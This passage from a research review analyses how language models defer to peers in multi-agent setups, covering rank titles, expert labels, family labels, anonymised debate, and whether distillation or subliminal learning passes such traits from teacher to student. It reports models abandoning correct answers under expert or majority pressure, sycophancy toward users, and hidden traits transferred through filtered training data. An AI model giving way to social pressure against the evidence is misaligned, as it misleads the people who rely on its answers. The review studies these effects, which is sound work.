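A simpler explanation for the higher rates in mixed pairs is that the two models disagreed more often. A model can move towards its partner only if their first ratings differ. Two copies of one model will often give a review the same number, and two different models will do so less often. If $s$ is the share of trials in which the first ratings differ, and $q$ is the switch rate, counting any move towards the partner as a switch, then

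$$\text{deference rate} = s \times q.$$

Suppose GPT-4.1-nano changes its answer in 85% of disagreements, regardless of its partner. If it disagrees with its copy in 50% of trials, its deference rate is 42.5%. If it disagrees with GPT-3.5-turbo in 90% of trials, the rate is 76.5%. These rates are close to the observed figures, even though the model is equally likely to change its answer in a disagreement with either partner.

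Barkett doesn't report how often the first ratings differed, but the confidence intervals contain a clue. For the two copies with equal status, the difference between their rates was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.0. Let $d$ be the share of trials in which exactly one of the two models moved, $\Delta$ the difference between their rates and $n$ the number of trials. The standard error of the difference is then

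$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}.$$

The interval implies a standard error of about 0.66 points. With 497 trials, that gives a $d$ of about 2%. If the copies had moved independently, $d$ would have been 49%. The same calculation for the mixed pair with equal status gives about 3%, compared with 36% for independent moves.

The two models in a pair nearly always both changed their ratings or both kept them. This would happen if they almost always moved towards each other when their first ratings differed, and kept their ratings when they matched. If so, the first ratings matched in about 56% of trials between copies and 22% of trials in the mixed pair, and that difference explains the supposed effect of ability. Some pairs may instead have kept their ratings because the ratings were only slightly apart, but the cause would still be the starting ratings rather than the partner's ability.

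Random variation could also be the cause, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the experiment had no condition in which a model rated the review again without a partner. If a model's ratings and its copy's ratings all vary at random around the same value, then when the copy's first rating is higher, the model's first rating was probably low and its second will tend to be higher. The second rating would fall on the partner's side of the first about two-thirds of the time, even if the partner had no influence.

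However, random moves would not usually happen in pairs. In this example, exactly one copy would move towards the other in half of all disagreements, but the confidence intervals imply that this was rare. Chance therefore probably explains only a small part of the movement.

If models with equal status already moved in nearly every disagreement, the titles could hardly have made the junior copy defer more. Its rate rose from 44.1% to 59.2%, but this could be because the copies disagreed more often. They received their different instructions before the first rating, which may have pushed those ratings apart. The senior copy, however, seems to have moved in only about 40% of disagreements.

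The mixed pair shows the same effect more directly. When GPT-4.1-nano was given the title of senior, its rate fell from 75.7% to 37.1%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's rate as the junior barely changed. In a real system, the title could therefore matter most for the larger model, which might ignore a correct objection from a smaller one.

The senior title had little effect on GPT-3.5-turbo, which still moved in 74.1% of trials. Barkett takes this as further evidence that ability overrides rank, but GPT-3.5-turbo may simply be worse at following instructions about its role. Giving the two titles to two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo would test this explanation, but the thesis has no such condition.

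### Expert labels and harmful changes

Film ratings have no exact right answer, so the thesis can't show whether a title makes a model's answers worse. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) used 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to contain the evidence for the answer.

A model answered each question once. The program then put that answer into three separate prompts. The first only asked the model to reconsider. The second also said that another assistant had given the opposite answer. The third added that this assistant specialised in the field. The other assistant was fictional, and the program always gave it the opposite of the model's first answer.

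The study covered GPT-4o-mini on the full set and GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, on 250 questions from a separate pool with somewhat different prompts:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed with no peer | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| Answers changed, anonymous peer | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Answers changed, expert peer | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| Right answers abandoned, anonymous peer | 10.0% | 5.8% |
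| Right answers abandoned, expert peer | 16.9% | 12.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected, anonymous peer | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| Wrong answers corrected, expert peer | 28.2% | 22.2% |
| Change in accuracy, expert peer | −11.0 points | −8.8 points |

The expert label raised the rate at which the models changed their answers by roughly 7 points, whether the first answer was right or wrong. Since most of the first answers were right, this lowered accuracy.

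Tang and Lin work out how selective a model would have to be to avoid a loss. If $a$ is its initial accuracy, $h$ the share of right answers it abandons and $b$ the share of wrong answers it corrects, accuracy rises only when

$$\frac{b}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

GPT-4o-mini started at 87.0% accuracy, so to avoid becoming less accurate it had to be about 6.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. With an expert peer, it was only 1.7 times as likely. GPT-5.6 Terra started at 89.2% and needed a ratio of about 8.3, but its ratio was 1.8.

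The label accounts for only part of the loss. It lowered accuracy by about 5.2 points compared with anonymous disagreement, though not for every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed slightly fewer answers when its peer was labeled an expert, and its accuracy was 2.4 points higher than with an anonymous peer.

GPT-5.6 Terra's answers also depended on prompt details unrelated to expertise. It changed 10.0% of its answers when told only that the other assistant had answered in a separate session earlier that day. The presence of any description therefore seems to explain nearly half of the increase from 6.8% to 13.6%. The prompts also contained different amounts of filler text, which could have affected the results.

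In the cleanest test, the anonymous peer and the expert made the same two-sentence argument, with the filler removed. The expert label raised the share of changed answers by 4.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.0 points for GPT-5.6 Terra. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Terra was −0.4 to 4.4, so this test alone doesn't establish an effect in that model. The average for GPT-5.6 Terra and three other recent models was also 2.0 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.3.

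Both models changed fewer answers when told that the expert "may be wrong". On 500 questions, GPT-4o-mini changed 7.4% of its answers for an expert with no such caveat and 2.2% for one with it. On 250 of those questions, GPT-5.6 Terra changed 13.6% and 9.2%. The expert label carried no information in this test, because the program attached it to the opposite of whatever the model had answered. In other settings the label usually does carry information, so giving more weight to an expert is often sensible.

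### Do smaller models respond more to rank?

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) compared models of different sizes. Two copies of the same model played people of unequal rank, such as a school principal and a teacher, and one tried to persuade the other. GPT-5 judged whether the attempt had succeeded, and human annotators agreed with its judgements about 80% of the time. The study measured authority bias as how much more often the persuader succeeded when it had the higher rank.

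| Model | Lower-ranking persuader succeeded | Higher-ranking persuader succeeded | Authority bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 points |

In a separate comparison within model families, the bias was 4.7 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.8 for the 72B model. For Mistral, it was 4.1 points at 7B and 3.3 at 24B. Vijjini and colleagues conclude that larger models may be more resistant to authority.

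The Llama result is doubtful because the paper contains two versions of it. For Llama 3.1 70B, the main results and an appendix both give 16.9% for the lower-ranking persuader, but the appendix gives 22.5% for the higher-ranking one instead of 18.5%. That would make the bias 5.6 points, almost the same as for the 8B model. GPT-4.1's bias also differs, at 3.7 points in the main results and 6.4 in the appendix. The paper explains neither difference.

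The design also makes the size comparison hard to interpret. Each model persuaded a copy of itself, so larger listeners also faced larger persuaders. The first two turns of each conversation came from an existing dataset, and the models wrote the rest. A model playing a principal may argue more forcefully than one playing a teacher, so the measure combines any effect of rank on the persuader's arguments with its effect on the listener.

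Tang and Lin avoid this problem by holding the peer's answer constant. On their 500 questions, labeling the peer an expert raised the share of changed answers by 8.0 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, more than three times the 2.4-point increase in Llama 3.3 70B.

However, the small model was also generally much readier to change its answers. When its peer was labeled an expert, it changed 27.8% of them, compared with 7.9% for the 70B model. Subtracting the effect of the label gives about 19.8% and 5.5% for an anonymous peer. The label therefore increased the number of changes by roughly 40% in both models, so by that measure the small model was no more sensitive to expertise than the 70B model.

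This explanation fits the results for an expert that agreed with the model's first answer, where the label reduced the share of changed answers by 10.2 points in the 8B model and only 0.2 points in the 70B model. Agreement can prevent a change only if the model would otherwise have changed its answer, and the 8B model did so far more often. The two models also differ in more than size, since Llama 3.3 is a later release than Llama 3.1.

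## Telling a model that its peers belong to its own family

A small Llama model might accept any answer more readily if the prompt attributes it to another Llama, as it might with a "senior expert". Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani tested this in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. Models followed a wrong majority more than twice as often when the prompt labeled the peers as their own family rather than as GPT models. But meaningless group names had an even larger effect, so the result may have little to do with family.

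### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

The team tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, four each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line-length test that used rows of equals signs as lines.

Each trial had two steps:

1. The model answered a question alone. The trial continued only if the answer was right.
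2. In a fresh prompt, the model saw the same question with the answers of seven peers, who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons. It then answered again, without seeing its own earlier answer.

The team wrote the peers' answers in advance, so no second model took part. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model chose the peers' wrong option.

In the neutral baseline, the prompt listed the peers only as "Participant 1", "Participant 2" and so on. In the family condition, it named the model's true family and stated that some participants belonged to it and others were GPT models. The label next to each answer then identified either all seven peers as own-family models or all seven as GPT models. Two other conditions used the same design with different groups. One assigned the model to "Group Blue" rather than "Group Green", and the other distinguished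 AI assistants from humans.

| Groups in the prompt | Peers in the model's group | Peers in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

Conformity to unlabelled peers, the neutral baseline, was 13.3%. The own-family label raised it by 3.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.0864), while the GPT label lowered it by a significant 6.4 points (p = 0.0068). Ten of the 12 models conformed more to own-family peers than to unlabelled ones. If the label had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, or somewhat more often because models from one family are not fully independent. The evidence that models conform less to peers from another family is therefore stronger than the evidence that they conform more to peers from their own.

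The baseline prompt also lacks the sentence about groups, so it differs from the family prompts in more than the labels. The two family prompts are the better comparison because they differ only in the peers' labels. The gap between them is 9.5 points (95% interval 6.8 to 12.1). A model's tendency to change its answer with no peer present can't easily explain this gap, because that tendency should be the same under both labels.

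### What the blue and green groups imply

The gap between blue and green peers was 12.2 points, larger than the gap between families, even though a colour carries no information about a peer's training, ability or typical mistakes. When Soffer and colleagues swapped the colours, so that the model belonged to the green group, the average rates changed by at most 0.6 points. The gap therefore depended on whether the peers shared the model's label, not on which colour it was.

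A family label could therefore raise conformity even if the model recognises nothing about its peers. The experiment can't rule out an additional effect of actually sharing a family, because the team always told each model its true family, to avoid role-play. A test with false labels would help. If a Llama model was told that it was a Qwen model and then followed peers labelled "Qwen", the cause would be the sentence in the prompt.

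GPT was also the only outside family in the study, so some of the drop to 6.9% could reflect something the models had learned about GPT in particular. A Llama model might respond differently to peers labelled "Gemma".

In another version, one of the seven peers gave the right answer:

| Peer with the right answer | Other peers are own-family | Other peers are GPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 6.9% |
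| One own-family model | 15.5% | 3.2% |
| One GPT model | 21.6% | 7.1% |

A correct GPT peer made the model more likely to follow its own family's wrong answer (p = 0.0041). A correct peer from its own family made it less likely to follow a wrong GPT majority. A dissenter with the same label as the majority made little difference. One possible reason is that mixing labels makes the division between the groups more noticeable. Companies that use another developer's model to catch errors a family shares could weaken that model's corrections by naming it.

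### The Llama-3.2-3B exception

Llama-3.2-3B followed unlabelled peers in 40.8% of trials, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. It is also the only model that Soffer and colleagues single out for conforming less under every group label, including labels it shared with its peers. Without Llama-3.2-3B, the own-family label raises conformity by 4.44 points and the effect becomes significant (p = 0.0017).

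The averages with and without this model reveal how far its own rate moved:

$$12 \times 3.10 - 11 \times 4.44 \approx -11.6 \text{ points}.$$

Its conformity therefore fell from 40.8% to about 29% when the prompt identified the peers as Llama models, the largest drop among the three shared labels. By the same calculation, it fell by about 4 percentage points for peers of its own colour and 1 point for fellow AI assistants.

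This result counts against the hypothesis that distillation causes deference within a family, because Llama-3.2-3B is a documented student of two larger Llama models. If distillation had taught it to defer to Llama models, telling it that its peers were Llama models should have made it follow them more often. Its 29% rate with own-family peers is still about twice the average of the other 11 models (15%). The model is unusually easy to sway, but the family name doesn't seem to be the reason.

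One model is weak evidence for or against an effect of distillation. Llama-3.2-3B is also the smallest of the 12 models, and Meta pruned it before distilling it, so its size or the pruning could also explain its behaviour. Its high baseline also left it more room to fall.

Some of that baseline comes from one task, line judgement. The model averaged 33.4% on the other eight tasks, which implies that it followed the wrong majority in nearly every line trial. Working alone, the two smallest models solved an average of only 48% of the line problems, and guessing would solve a third, so many of the right answers that Llama-3.2-3B abandoned there may have been lucky guesses. If the family labels had stopped it from copying on this task alone, its average over all nine would have fallen by up to 11 points.

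Llama-3.2-3B isn't the only distilled model in the study, because Google used distillation for all four Gemma models. Only two of the 12 models, including Llama-3.2-3B, failed to conform more when told that their peers belonged to their own family. At least three of the four Gemma models must therefore have conformed more, as did at least six of the seven remaining models. Since some distilled models conformed more and at least one didn't, the study gives no sign that distillation determines how a model responds to its family's name.

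### Step-by-step reasoning and model size

These results all come from models that had to answer with a single letter. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason first, conformity to unlabelled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Conformity was 8.1% with own-family peers and 4.7% with GPT peers, and neither rate differed significantly from the new 6.7% baseline. They conclude that reasoning largely removes the effect of group membership.

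That conclusion is too strong for family labels, because the direct gap between own-family and GPT peers shrank from 9.5 points to 3.3 but remained significant (p = 0.0017). The gap between AI and human peers was no longer significant, at 0.8 points (p = 0.21).

The study's comparison of model sizes uses only unlabelled peers. The table shows how conformity changed on eight tasks as more of the seven peers gave the right answer:

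| Peers with the right answer | Up to 4B (2 models) | 7B to 14B (6 models) | 27B and above (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The large models conformed less as soon as one peer gave the right answer. The smaller ones changed little until there were nearly as many right answers as wrong ones, as if they were responding to how many peers gave each answer. If small models do behave this way, a single larger model from the same family might have little influence on one that also sees several other peers' answers. The first column depends heavily on Llama-3.2-3B, though, which is one of only two models in it.

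Across the 12 models, the correlation between size and conformity to a unanimous majority was −0.47 (not significant) without reasoning and −0.78 (p = 0.003) with it. Soffer and colleagues attribute the larger models' lower conformity to their greater knowledge. In line with Hussain and Nielbo's results, each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the others found hardest. But size and accuracy were almost perfectly correlated in this group (0.95), so data from these 12 models alone can't separate their effects.

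The prompts never mentioned the peers' sizes, which is the main limitation for studying deference to a larger model from the same family. A peer labelled "Llama" could have been the 3B model or the 70B one. The peers were also always wrong and gave no reasons, whereas a larger model would usually be right and could explain its answer.

A label that included model size might work differently from a family name alone, because it would also suggest reliability. Soffer and colleagues tested something similar by marking peers as having or lacking a safety credential. When the prompt gave no credential for the model itself, the model followed a wrong majority in 19.6% of trials if the majority had the credential and in 6.2% if it didn't. A label can evidently influence a model that doesn't share it. A simple next step would be to present the same answers under the labels "Llama 3.1 8B" and "Llama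 3.1 70B".

### Hiding who gave each answer

*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured the effect of a label another way, by removing it from debates between copies of one model. Five copies answered a question, and each then saw the answer and reasoning of one other copy before answering again.

They measured two rates, counting only cases in which the copy and its peer had disagreed. They define conformity as the share of these cases in which the copy switches to its peer's answer, and obstinacy as the share in which it keeps its own. The two rates can add up to less than 100% because the copy may switch to a third answer.

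To separate the effect of the labels from the copy's existing beliefs, Choi and colleagues treat those beliefs as amounts of support for each answer. Let $a_{\text{own}}$ and $a_{\text{peer}}$ be the support for the copy's own answer and its peer's answer before the exchange. Seeing the two answers again adds $w_{\text{own}}$ to one and $w_{\text{peer}}$ to the other. If $T$ is the total support for all answers afterwards, then

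$$\text{conformity} = \frac{a_{\text{peer}} + w_{\text{peer}}}{T}, \qquad \text{obstinacy} = \frac{a_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{own}}}{T}.$$

Suppose a copy starts with a support of 3 for its own answer, 2 for its peer's and 1 for the rest. If the exchange adds 3 to the peer's answer and 1 to its own, the total is 10, so conformity is 50% and obstinacy is 40%. If it adds 2 to each, conformity is 40% and obstinacy is 50%. The copy starts with the same beliefs in both cases, so it favours its peer in the first case only because the weights are unequal.

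The standard prompt labels the copy's earlier answer "your most recent opinion" and lists the peer's among "other agents' opinions". The anonymous prompt labels the two answers "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2", in random order. The identity bias coefficient is conformity minus obstinacy under the standard prompt, minus the same difference under the anonymous one. It is positive when the standard prompt's labels push a copy towards its peer's answer.

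Choi and colleagues tested five models on four benchmarks, and the coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations. The table shows conformity, then obstinacy, on professional medicine questions from MMLU:

| Model | Labels visible | Labels hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3%, 39.2% | 39.2%, 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.4%, 48.6% | 40.8%, 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.9%, 27.4% | 49.8%, 47.1% |
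| Qwen 2.5 32B | 80.0%, 19.2% | 51.2%, 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 61.8%, 38.2% | 50.9%, 47.3% |

Qwen 2.5 32B switched to the answer of an equally capable copy in 80% of disagreements. Without this comparison, a researcher who saw it switch that often for a larger Qwen model might have attributed the result to deference to size. The 32B model had a higher coefficient than the 7B model on the medicine questions but a lower one on the other three benchmarks, so the bias doesn't consistently grow or shrink with model size.

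The near-equal rates with hidden labels are unsurprising. Both answers come from copies of one model and appear in random order, so nothing in the prompt distinguishes a copy's own answer from its peer's. Over many disagreements, the copies should choose their own answer and their peer's equally often, even if they choose at random. The remaining difference for Llama 3.1 8B must come from chance or from some detail of the procedure.

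The direction of the switches is better evidence that hiding the labels improves judgement. With the labels hidden, copies of Qwen 2.5 32B answering the medicine questions switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but from a wrong answer to a peer's right one only 14.9% less often. Overall accuracy still changed little across the benchmarks tested. Choi and colleagues argue that debate between copies shouldn't be expected to raise accuracy, because it adds no new information on average. If each copy gives the right answer 70% of the time, about 70% of the added support goes to that answer, so its share of the support stays the same.

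The coefficient probably measures more than identity, because the two prompts differ in other ways. The standard prompt always puts the peer's answer last, immediately before an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions". A model could easily take this as a request to use the peer's answer. Keeping the labels but randomising the order and rewording the instruction would show how much of the bias comes from the labels.

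### What hiding names cannot do

Hiding the source of an answer can reduce accuracy when the peer is better. In the earlier example with independent errors, if the small model can't tell which answer is the larger model's and chooses at random whenever they disagree, it scores 72.5% instead of 85%. Choi and colleagues didn't encounter this problem, because their debaters were equally capable. Even in their test with "heterogeneous" agents, the debaters were copies of one model with different personas, such as a doctor and a programmer.

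Removing names from only part of a system may also have little effect. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, adapted the coefficient to groups of three models that scored political statements from −2 to +2, received one another's scores and reasons, and then revised their scores. Hiding the model names in this exchange changed the average movement towards the peers by less than 0.02 points, both in three single-model groups and in a mixed group. However, a fact-checking model's name was still visible. When Dietrich hid that too, he found that visible names had increased movement towards peers in the single-model groups and reduced it in the mixed one. The names were plain identifiers such as "gpt-5.2", and a model may be unable to identify its own, which could be one reason the names had less effect than an explicit sentence about the model's group.

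Hiding names also leaves each model's reasoning and style visible. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), Dietrich trained a small classifier to attribute anonymous political analyses to Claude, GPT, Gemini, Mistral or an unknown source. On 24 new statements it scored 0.978 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Language models without this training varied widely. Given 40 labelled examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the source almost perfectly, while Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.387. Some models could therefore recognise a relative's answer without seeing its name, although the task was only to tell families apart, which is probably easier than telling a large Llama from a small one.

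## What distillation passes from teacher to student

Distillation rewards a small model for agreeing with its teacher unprompted, but it doesn't directly reward deference, which would mean switching to the teacher's answer after seeing it. A student could still become deferential as a side effect, because teachers can pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. But large models don't reliably pass such traits to small ones, and no experiment yet shows that distillation makes a small model defer to its teacher.

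### The distillation objective

Distillation reduces the difference between the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities. The usual measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $q(x)$ is the teacher's probability for token $x$ and $p(x)$ is the student's, it is

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. It differs from the sum that Google minimised for Gemma 2 by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so minimising either produces the same student.

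Suppose the text is a multiple-choice question, the next token is A, B or C, and the correct answer is B:

| Next token | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| KL divergence from the teacher | 0 | 0.341 | 0.007 |

Before distillation, the student favoured answer B. It has since learned to favour C, the teacher's wrong answer, so the two models will now make the same mistake when a program asks them separately. The student is not deferring to the teacher, because the prompt never contained the teacher's answer.

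Developers often combine this objective with ordinary training on the real next token. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the combined loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the student follows the teacher. If the real next token is B and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the loss is lowest when the student gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.06, 0.52 and 0.42. This student answers correctly, but the teacher's wrong answer is a close second. Lu and Liu generally got better students from a mixture than from the teacher's probabilities alone.

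Deference depends on how the student responds to a different kind of prompt, one with the question, the student's first answer and a peer's answer. If the training text includes such prompts, the same formula trains the student to respond as the teacher would in that position. If the teacher would keep the first answer, the student learns to keep it too. The formula has no term for who gave an answer, so it can't directly reward the student for trusting its teacher.

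Successful distillation also leaves fewer disagreements in which the student could defer to the teacher. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would never disagree with it, so its switch rate would be undefined.

### How a student might still learn to give way

Distillation text may include conversations in which someone challenges an answer, and a teacher that gives in easily would train its student to do the same. But large models are often harder to sway than small ones, so copying them could make a student less deferential.

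In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), Qwen 2.5 72B held its position for an average of 4.90 turns in debates with a user who kept disagreeing, while Qwen 2.5 7B lasted only 0.83. DeepSeek-R1 lasted 4.85 turns. One of R1's students was the hardest model to persuade in Roy's thesis. It may have copied R1's habit of standing firm, but its training in long reasoning could also explain the result.

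Distillation could also leave a student with weakly held answers. The student in the example gives B a probability of 0.52 and C a probability of 0.42, so the odds of C against B are 0.81. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, a peer's bare answer multiplied such odds by about 1.8 for Qwen3.5-9B. An effect of that size would raise the odds to 1.45, so the student would switch to C. A model trained only on the text might give B a probability of 0.80 and C a probability of 0.15. The same effect would raise its odds only from 0.19 to 0.34, so it would keep B.

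Research on user pushback supports part of this account. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 trials on eleven models, each with a matching control that left out the user's challenge. A challenge had an effect several times larger when a model was close to undecided, but about half of the largest total effects came from items the model was certain about. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of a user's disagreement from that of the alternative answer the user proposed. For short factual answers, the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect.

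A weakly held answer could easily look like loyalty to the teacher. The student in the example would switch to C but not to A, and its teacher is more likely than an unrelated model to propose C. But the student would also switch if an unrelated model proposed C.

A third source could be conversational training, in which a model learns from examples of an assistant giving way. *Not One Belief* cites earlier research that linked instruction tuning and human ratings that reward agreement to sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's view even when it is wrong. In the multi-turn debates, base models were steadier after one disagreement than versions with conversational training. Some of that steadiness may be repetition, since the base models tended to produce the same output turn after turn. The study found no clear difference between the two kinds of model when the user's question contained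 a false assumption.

Most chat models get conversational training whether or not they are distilled, so deference that comes from this training wouldn't be an effect of distillation itself. Conversational training and distillation can overlap, as in Gemma 2, where a larger teacher wrote most of the example replies. But none of these explanations explains why a student would treat its teacher differently from another peer with the same answer.

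### A preference for bears

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through training data that seems unrelated to it. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, had it write data such as number sequences, and removed every explicit reference to the animal. Students trained on this data still acquired the preference.

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from different random weights. Their theory was that when two models share their starting weights, training one on the other's outputs tends to move it in the direction the other has already moved. Models of different sizes have different numbers of weights and normally can't share starting weights, so the theory gave little reason to expect hidden traits to pass from a large model to a small relative.

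Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that such traits can pass between sizes after all. Their main test of size used Pythia, a family of open research models, and a method close to ordinary distillation:

1. They fine-tuned a teacher on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned in passing that bears were everyone's favourite animal.
2. They gave a fresh student the first 64 tokens of an ordinary document and had it write a continuation.
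3. They removed prompts and continuations that mentioned bears or used related words.
4. The teacher supplied its next-token probabilities for the student's text, and training moved the student's probabilities towards them. The loss was the KL divergence with $p$ and $q$ swapped.
5. They measured the probability of "bear" after prompts such as "The animal I admire most is the", and subtracted the result for a control student whose teacher had learned from documents without animals.

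Tang and colleagues ran this with five sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, in all 25 ordered pairs, including each model with itself. They added a 6.9B Pythia teacher and several pairs from other families. A pair counted as showing transfer if the average probability of "bear" rose by at least 0.02 and the 95% interval lay above zero. The preference passed between 26 of the 30 pairs of different models:

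| Teacher and student | Pairs with transfer |
|---|---|
| Smaller Pythia teaching a larger one | 10 of 10 |
| Larger Pythia teaching a smaller one (up to 2.8B) | 7 of 10 |
| Pythia 6.9B teaching a smaller one | 3 of 4 |
| Pythia and AMD-OLMo, or Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 6 of 6 |

All four failures had Pythia-160M as the student and a teacher with at least 1 billion parameters. Pythia-160M also learned little from the 410M model, although that pair met the threshold. It could learn the preference, because it did so from a teacher of its own size. As a teacher, it passed the preference to every larger Pythia student about as well as to a Pythia-160M student.

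The large teachers had the least success with Pythia-160M, and the smallest teacher succeeded with every larger student. This is the opposite of what we would expect if traits simply passed from large models to small ones. The ratio of sizes doesn't explain the pattern either. Pythia-410M is about 2.5 times the size of the 160M model, and the 1B model is about 2.5 times the size of the 410M, but only the first pair transferred traits clearly better in one direction than the other.

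Belonging to the same family as the teacher did not determine how much of the preference a student picked up. In 13 of the 30 pairs, a teacher built from a different model passed on more of it than one built from the student's own base model. For example, AMD-OLMo-1B passed on more to Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B than teachers built from those models did.

Tang and colleagues argue that passing on a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities that develop at different times. They tested this with pretraining checkpoints of 160M-parameter models. A teacher from step 2,000 could pass the preference to students from much later steps, but later teachers passed almost none of it to a student from step 2,000, even though their own preference was stronger.

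Small models aren't always the better teachers. In a separate experiment, students trained on number sequences written by the teacher instead of on the teacher's probabilities, and Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M taught each other about equally well on average. The effect was much weaker between the two sizes than between copies of one model. When the teacher was the other size, 18% of students beat every control, compared with 97% when teacher and student came from the same model. Among the students that beat every control, the median gain was 1.9 percentage points with a teacher of the other size and 35.3 with a teacher from the same model.

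Students don't always learn more from a larger teacher in ordinary distillation either. Lu and Liu trained a 1.7B student with teachers of several sizes. When each teacher had trained on 300 billion tokens, the student's accuracy on standard tests improved by 4.3% with a teacher of its own size, 3.5% with a 3.8B teacher and 2.8% with an 8B one. When the teachers had trained on only 30 billion tokens, the order was reversed.

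The bear experiments are weak evidence about deference. Tang and colleagues used small base models without conversational training and deliberately introduced the preference. Much of the preference passed through the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which the student still received even though the text contained no animals. When the team removed those names from the loss in a related experiment, almost none of the preference passed from the 160M model to the 410M one. Deference depends on what a model does after seeing another answer, so there may be no comparable set of words that transmits it.

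### Traces of a teacher in released models

Some released students show clear traces of their teacher's style. To detect these traces, Jang and colleagues replaced each word of a response with its part-of-speech tag and counted sequences of three to five tags. They compared these patterns with those of several possible teachers, accounting for how similar the candidates were to one another.

Researchers tested a method for identifying a model's teacher on the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and on twelve public models that other groups had made from those two. On all four sets of prompts, the method correctly identified R1 as the teacher of all fourteen models and ruled it out for the two base models before distillation. Ten of the twelve derived models had been trained further without any new responses from R1, so the trace of a teacher can survive later changes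 to a model.

That result shows that distillation can have a lasting effect on grammar, but a student can keep R1's sentence patterns and still reject R1's answers. The students had also trained directly on R1's written responses, so a lasting effect on style is less surprising than a lasting effect on how they treat peers would be.

Related models also share some unusual answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Most models gave the same common answers whatever their family, and "oak" made up 95% of the trees. Parikh therefore looked for matches on rarer answers, adjusting for how often each model avoided common answers and how rare its alternatives were when it did.

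With those habits taken into account, none of the 5,460 pairs of models stood out, but each pair had too few rare matches for a sensitive test. When Parikh pooled the pairs by family, related pairs scored 6.01 higher than unrelated pairs on a measure that gave more weight to rarer matches. The difference was 2.66 in simulations that kept the same habits but redrew the particular words. Of the 93 models with a relative in the study, 56 were most similar to a relative, compared with about 43 in the simulations.

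This is agreement rather than deference, because no model saw another's answer. It is also evidence about model families in general rather than distillation, since models in a family can share training data and fine-tuning methods without one being distilled from the other. Even models that descend from the same base can still differ widely, as DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 do. Their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories.

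Fine-tuning on example answers can also bring unrelated models closer together. Parikh tracked OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, through its stages of training. The share of its answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% after supervised fine-tuning and changed little after that. Part of the rise came from the base model learning to answer the question at all. Still, fine-tuning of this kind could make two small models agree with a large one even if neither had learned from it.

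Vicidomini's study of how small models internally arrange categories of true and false statements provides evidence on the other side. Its clearest comparison was between Llama-3.2-1B, a documented student, and TinyLlama-1.1B, which had no teacher. They share an architecture and are nearly the same size. A simple classifier using their internal states separated true statements from false ones equally well in both, scoring 0.831 on a scale where chance is 0.5. TinyLlama's arrangement of categories was also closer to the other models' than Llama's was, with an average agreement of 0.817 compared with 0.761.

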